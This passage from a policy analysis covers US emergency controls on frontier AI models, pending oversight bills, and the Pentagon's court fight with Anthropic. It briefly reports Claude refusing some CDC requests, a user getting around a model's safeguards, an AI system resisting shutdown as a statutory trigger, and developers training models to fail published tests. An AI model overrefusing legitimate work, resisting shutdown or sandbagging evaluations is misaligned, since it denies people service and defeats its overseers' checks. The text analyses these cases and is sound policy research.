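| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | Anthropic would have known which abilities could trigger a review |
| June 12 | Lutnick's letter took effect at once | BIS would have needed a written CAISI finding and, unless the criteria allowed an exception, given notice |
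| June 14 | Both models were still off | Latest date for the four committees to receive the finding |
| June 16 | Bloomberg published the letter | Congress would have had the evidence for two days |
| June 26 | Lutnick exempted chosen partners | An appeal or a request to narrow the order could have been under way |
| June 30 | Commerce lifted the controls | The order would have had 12 days left |
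| July 12 | No controls remained | The order would have lapsed without new evidence |

These limits would have made the largest difference on June 12, when BIS probably could not have acted. Officials described a possible cyberattack and published no evidence that anyone had suffered harm, let alone broad and ongoing harm. CAISI might not have supplied a finding either, since Anthropic later said that CAISI had praised the original safeguards. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders wrote that the abilities shown were already available elsewhere.

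If the weakness was as serious as Sacks claimed, however, a standard of ongoing harm would have left the model online while CAISI tested it. That standard is too strict here, because a government should be able to act on strong evidence of an attack that hasn't happened yet. The FRONTIER Act's wording, which covers a "present or impending" risk, is better.

Even if CAISI had written a finding, much of the rest could have happened the same way. The proposal doesn't bar an order from covering every foreigner, so Anthropic might still have had to turn the models off for Americans too, unless it persuaded officials to narrow the order. The proposal also doesn't settle how officials choose trusted partners.

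The order lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The Atlantic Council argued that the limit would have kept the order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip", but Anthropic made its commitments well within 30 days. A company that has lost its best product has good reason to settle quickly, so legally defining what officials may demand would probably matter more than setting an expiry date.

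The proposal would not have covered OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. Officials made a request and OpenAI agreed, so there was no order to justify. But the request might have carried less weight if BIS had needed CAISI's finding before it could threaten any action.

### Emergencies and speed

The strongest practical argument against requiring written findings is that a dangerous model can do harm in hours. The FRONTIER Act would address this by letting the commerce secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment. The secretary could skip notice by explaining in writing why there was no time for it. The provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding. Congress would receive every order within three days.

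This is fast enough, but the provisional order can last a long time. If Commerce had issued one on June 12, it could have lasted until July 27, well after the actual dispute ended. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day, the secretary could have taken until July 12 to decide. A separate request to cancel the order would have required an answer within 14 days, by June 26. A seven-day provisional order would leave time to test a reported weakness and would reduce the pressure to make promises, although a small evaluator might struggle to finish in a week.

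The bill's definition of danger is more demanding. The secretary would have had to find a material risk that the model would help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For a cyber weapon, the model would also have to provide help that the public could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's evidence that other models could write the same code would have counted against the order.

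### Secrecy, cooperation and gaps

According to De Mooy, export rules have long included published limits, such as key lengths and processor performance, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy was responding to the objection, which officials may raise, that published criteria show adversaries what to look for. An attacker learns little about how to hack from knowing that officials restrict models above a certain level of hacking ability. Publishing test questions would be more harmful, because a developer could train a model to fail them.

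Developers may also stop showing models to CAISI if its findings can lead to a shutdown. Anthropic and OpenAI have shared models voluntarily since 2024, but CAISI has had no power over them, so their cooperation doesn't show what they would do under the proposal. The Atlantic Council argues that the conditions for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. That would require compulsory access, or at least a threshold that officials can check from outside.

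The FRONTIER Act relies partly on private verifiers, which the largest developers would have to hire. The verifiers would have access to internal records and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. CAISI would then not have to persuade companies, but a verifier that depends on developers for business may hesitate to report one of them. The bill would require verifiers to be independent of the industry, and would require GAO, the audit office, to report on their independence every year.

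A narrow rule can also miss the danger it was meant to address. The Kill Switch Act allows orders after a "covered incident", such as an AI system resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths through unintended conduct. A user getting around Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have qualified. Officials could still have used export law, as they did in June, because the bill leaves their other powers in place. A gap in one rule can lead officials to stretch another, so narrow limits work best alongside a lawful emergency power broad enough for real emergencies.

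### A new agency or tighter limits

Congress could instead create an agency whose main job is AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considered approval rules modeled on those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, under which a developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. It concluded that this would require new legislation from Congress, and that ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for AI.

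A specialist agency would remove the two causes of drift that come from a mismatched mandate. The other causes would remain, and the agency would have a stronger motive to expand its own rules. Other agencies might lack the expertise to contradict it.

The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course by creating an under secretary of commerce for AI security. This officer would write the rules and license the verifiers, while the commerce secretary would keep the power to issue emergency orders. The office would be specialized but not very independent, because the secretary would appoint the under secretary.

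Tighter limits on existing agencies are the better first step because they would also bind any agency Congress created later. But limits can't replace expertise. A rule that makes BIS wait for CAISI's finding does little good if CAISI has too few people to write that finding, so increasing CAISI's funding is more urgent than creating a new agency.

Existing offices can also gain expertise cheaply. The BIS STRENGTH Act would let BIS recruit up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, a power that would expire after five years, according to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

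### Bills pending in December 2026

No bill contains the Atlantic Council's full arrangement. The closest one on pre-release review is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the rules and the NSA would evaluate models for up to 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. A company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The bill would separate testing from rulemaking but give the testing to an intelligence agency.

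| Bill | Limits on officials | Remaining room for drift |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Written findings, expiry dates, conditions for ending an order, a threshold they can only raise | Long provisional orders; other grounds for restriction |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders only after an incident, and in proportion to it; cost and revenue thresholds | No expiry date; yearly changes to definitions |
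| American AI Security Act | Deadlines for review; separate evaluator | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| Remote Access Security Act | Advance notice to Congress of new rules | Broad "foreign policy" ground |

None of these four seems likely to become law before the new Congress meets in January, when pending bills lapse. Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November without Obernolte's agreement, according to Lau and colleagues, so its limits may change. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on model safety, but thought divided government made the scope and timing uncertain.

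Chip controls are much closer to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act and MATCH Act to the annual defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act originally gave Congress 30 days to block certain chip licenses, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Lau and colleagues described a later version that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

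A statutory ban on exporting certain chips would stop officials from allowing exports in exchange for magnets or a share of sales. But the ban could become outdated, as the 1998 satellite law did when it kept ordinary satellites under arms licensing for years after foreign companies had caught up. Requiring a review of the list of banned chips every two years, with power to remove outdated ones, would reduce that risk and keep most of the protection against bargaining.

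## Courts, legislatures and auditors as checks on drift

Until Congress passes one of these bills, people who think an agency has stretched a compute or model-access rule must persuade a court, a legislature or an auditor to correct it afterward. Courts have corrected agencies in fields outside export control, though sometimes slowly.

### Drug control and assisted suicide

In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court considered an official's use of a power outside his own field. Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients who ask for them. The federal Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to fight drug abuse and trafficking, covers these drugs, and a regulation under it requires every prescription to have a "legitimate medical purpose". In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft converted this rule, in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, by declaring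 that helping someone die was not such a purpose. He apparently consulted nobody outside the Justice Department. Under his interpretation, a doctor who helped a patient die could lose the right to prescribe controlled drugs.

The Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that Congress had put the attorney general in charge of registering doctors and enforcing the law, but required him to accept the health secretary's scientific and medical findings when deciding which drugs to control. Kennedy concluded that Congress had not meant to leave medical judgments to "an executive official who lacks medical expertise". He also refused to defer to the department's reading of its own regulation, because the regulation mostly repeated the statute's words. Deferring in such cases would let an agency copy a vague phrase from a statute and then claim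 special authority to interpret it.

Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a "legitimate medical purpose", in its ordinary sense, excludes causing death. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the attorney general should be the one to settle a disputed medical question.

A company could use Kennedy's argument against the June 2026 order, because the Commerce Department's export licensing office restricted models it had not tested. But ECRA is older than CAISI and gives it no role. The closest equivalent to the health secretary's role is the interagency process that ECRA requires for identifying emerging technologies.

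### Tariffs under an emergency law

In February 2025 President Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which had supported export controls before ECRA. The act lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency but never mentions tariffs or duties. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled 7–4 against the tariffs. The court reasoned that Congress names tariffs expressly when it wants to allow them, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Affirms Invalidation Of Trump's IEEPA Tariffs*.

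The Supreme Court reached the same result, by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. Three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of such economic importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

The correction took just over a year. The tariffs stayed in force during the appeals, importers paid well over $100 billion, and the Court did not say how they would get it back. Trump quickly announced new tariffs under a different law with tighter limits, which caps them at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

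Ashcroft's rule took longer to reach the Supreme Court, more than four years, but did less damage because a federal judge blocked it within weeks. An early order suspending a rule can matter more to the people affected than the date of the final judgment.

ECRA has a similar gap over remote use of software and chips, so *Learning Resources* helps anyone challenging the June order or the November 2026 rule. The government could answer that Congress wrote ECRA to control technology but did not write the emergency law to raise revenue.

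### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Federal courts issued conflicting rulings in 2026 on the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company's terms allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

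In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the label would have treated the company as a danger to national security and using the Act would have treated it as essential.

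On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defense. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic under two statutes.

Congress wrote section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Section 3252, adopted in the defense act for fiscal 2011, addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal purchasing, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

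### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that a military can't let a supplier decide which lawful operations its software will support. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had said in December 2025 that officials would have to call for permission to exceed one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

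The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. According to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This risk is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do.

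Several facts weaken the case for treating Anthropic as a saboteur. The disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the military operation. Anthropic also can't access or change a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

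### Two courts and two statutes

On August 27 Lin ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless". She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found signs that officials had written their reasons after the decision. Michael's four-page memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael e-mailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

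The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. He said his office had the relevant expertise and had taken over such assessments after a reorganization. Lin answered that nobody had changed the regulation. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

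On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system might "fail to engage" as expected. The majority accepted that Anthropic might mean well but decided that section 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

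| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | Officials punished criticism | Officials acted over a contract term |
| Notice and hearing | Anthropic was entitled to them beforehand | A chance to respond afterward was enough |
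| Result | Designation canceled | Designation upheld |

The different statutes explain only part of the conflict, because both courts also had to decide why Hegseth acted. Lin relied on his and Trump's posts and the hasty paperwork. The D.C. Circuit relied on the Pentagon's record of dealing with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Both could be partly right, since the refusal may have started the dispute and anger at the criticism may have made the response harsher.

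The majority's reading of section 4713 has support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in the later law. But every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could label any of them. Law firms noticed that the same reasoning could cover a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. Her reading fits the law's purpose better. The statute also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority weakened that safeguard by accepting Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over checking each system.

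### Where the cases stand

The Pentagon may therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may use it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) thought the dissent and the conflict with the California case improved the odds. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse.

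In California, Lin made her temporary block permanent. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September ruling, reported no further action in that case.

### Why courts check export controls less

Lin could test Hegseth's reasons because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed statutory authority. ECRA exempts export controls from that kind of review, so most of the arguments that won in California would fail against an export control or be much harder to make.

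| Argument | Result in California | Against an export control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials punished speech | Won | Available |
| No notice or hearing | Won | Available but weak, since courts recognize no general right to export |
| Outside the statute | Won | Available only for extreme cases |
| Officials skipped required steps | Won | Mostly unavailable |
| Arbitrary reasons | Won | Unavailable |

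Courts can sometimes stop an official from acting beyond their legal power (*ultra vires*) even without the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass" in 2025, and they generally succeed only if an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition. ECRA specifically bans license fees, so the 15% payments from Nvidia and AMD are the best target for such a claim. But the two companies agreed to pay, and it is hard to see who else could show enough harm to sue. The June order is harder to challenge because ECRA does not expressly ban regulating online use.

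Companies can still bring constitutional claims, as cryptographers could in the 1990s. These claims offer more protection to a company that officials punish for its opinions than to one caught by an overbroad rule. Anthropic might have been able to claim in June that it was punished for its opinions, given its history with the administration, but an ordinary customer would not.

Secrecy also weakens review. A company that receives an is-informed letter has reason to keep quiet about it, as encryption exporters did, because it needs the same office's approval for its next sale. Customers and competitors who never learn of the letter can't sue over it.

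Judges are also reluctant to question decisions about national security. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. At the May hearing, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

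The D.C. Circuit's deference has limits. It partly overturned a ruling that had let the Pentagon list a drone maker as a Chinese military company, because officials had given no public rationale (Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*). But when it finds only procedural errors, it has sometimes left a designation in place while officials correct them.

Finally, officials can end a case by withdrawing the order, as they did after the Legion lawsuit and in the encryption cases. A court may continue the case if the government hasn't made it "absolutely clear" that the conduct won't happen again. Lin relied on this rule when she made her block permanent. Someone suing over the June order could cite Kessler's July warning that BIS had tools to use against uncooperative companies. But the plaintiff would have to keep paying lawyers after the order had ended. Even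 Anthropic's quick success in March took more than two weeks, almost as long as the June order lasted.

### What Congress can do

Hearings can bring out facts that no court has asked for. At the House Foreign Affairs Committee's July 2026 hearing on BIS's budget, Kessler admitted that the June order had skipped interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

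Hearings don't force officials to act on what members say. In October 2025 four committee chairmen asked BIS to use its powers over communications technology in several high-risk sectors, and in July Bill Huizenga, a Republican, was still asking why it had not. Kessler responded to calls for more rules by saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global.

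Reporting duties have a similar weakness. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. His six identical letters left this out, and the committees did not ask for it. The omission had consequences only because Anthropic sued and Lin counted it as a violation. ECRA's exemption would probably prevent a company from making the same argument about an export control.

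Congress has more influence through the budget. BIS was asking for a large increase in enforcement money, so members could attach conditions. For example, since December 2014 Congress's spending laws have barred the Justice Department from using money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court let defendants who had followed state law use the ban to stop their prosecutions.

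A similar condition could bar BIS from spending money to restrict an AI model without a written finding from CAISI. It would be easier to pass than a separate law because the president could not veto it without also vetoing the agency's funding. But Congress would have to renew it in each spending act, and officials could try to act through another department.

Congress can also cancel a new regulation by simple majorities under the Congressional Review Act, without a Senate filibuster, but the president can veto the cancellation. The procedure doesn't apply to a rule aimed at one company, so it would not cover most is-informed letters, which gives officials another reason to prefer them.

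### The new Congress

Democrats will run the committees from January 2027, and Meeks would normally become chairman of the one that oversees BIS. A chairman can call hearings and issue subpoenas, while the senior minority member mostly depends on officials' cooperation. ECRA already entitles the responsible committees to see confidential licensing information if either the chairman or the senior minority member asks, but a committee can't publish it unless it decides that withholding it would harm the national interest.

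Law firms expect closer oversight of both chip sales and model rules, but it may not reduce drift. Many members of Congress from both parties want tighter chip controls, so they may press BIS to extend its rules faster and question it mainly when it grants licenses. Committee oversight of satellite exports in 1998 likewise produced controls that outlasted the reason for them. Meeks's complaint about private letters is more useful as a check because it concerns how officials make rules, whether the rules are strict or loose.

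### Auditors

Auditors can read files that outsiders never see. Each large department has an inspector general who investigates it from inside, while GAO works for Congress. ECRA's confidentiality rules don't let BIS withhold licensing records from GAO, so GAO, unlike a private plaintiff, could compare every is-informed letter with the purpose BIS gave for the underlying rule.

Auditors can only recommend changes, and their reports usually come late. The FDIC's inspector general described the campaign against tax-refund loans years after the last bank had stopped offering them. Audits also depend on records, and the FDIC's examiners often hadn't kept them. BIS's letters are at least in writing, unlike the daily talks that settled the terms for Anthropic's models.

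Inspectors general also have less job security than the head of GAO. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The president can't dismiss the head of GAO, who serves a 15-year term, so GAO is the better choice for auditing a decision in which the White House took part.

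Britain's surveillance commissioners offer a model for such audits because their inspectors visited public bodies regularly, without waiting for complaints. If GAO read each year's "is-informed" letters, it could publish how many BIS sent, how many concerned AI models, and how many BIS later withdrew, without naming any company.
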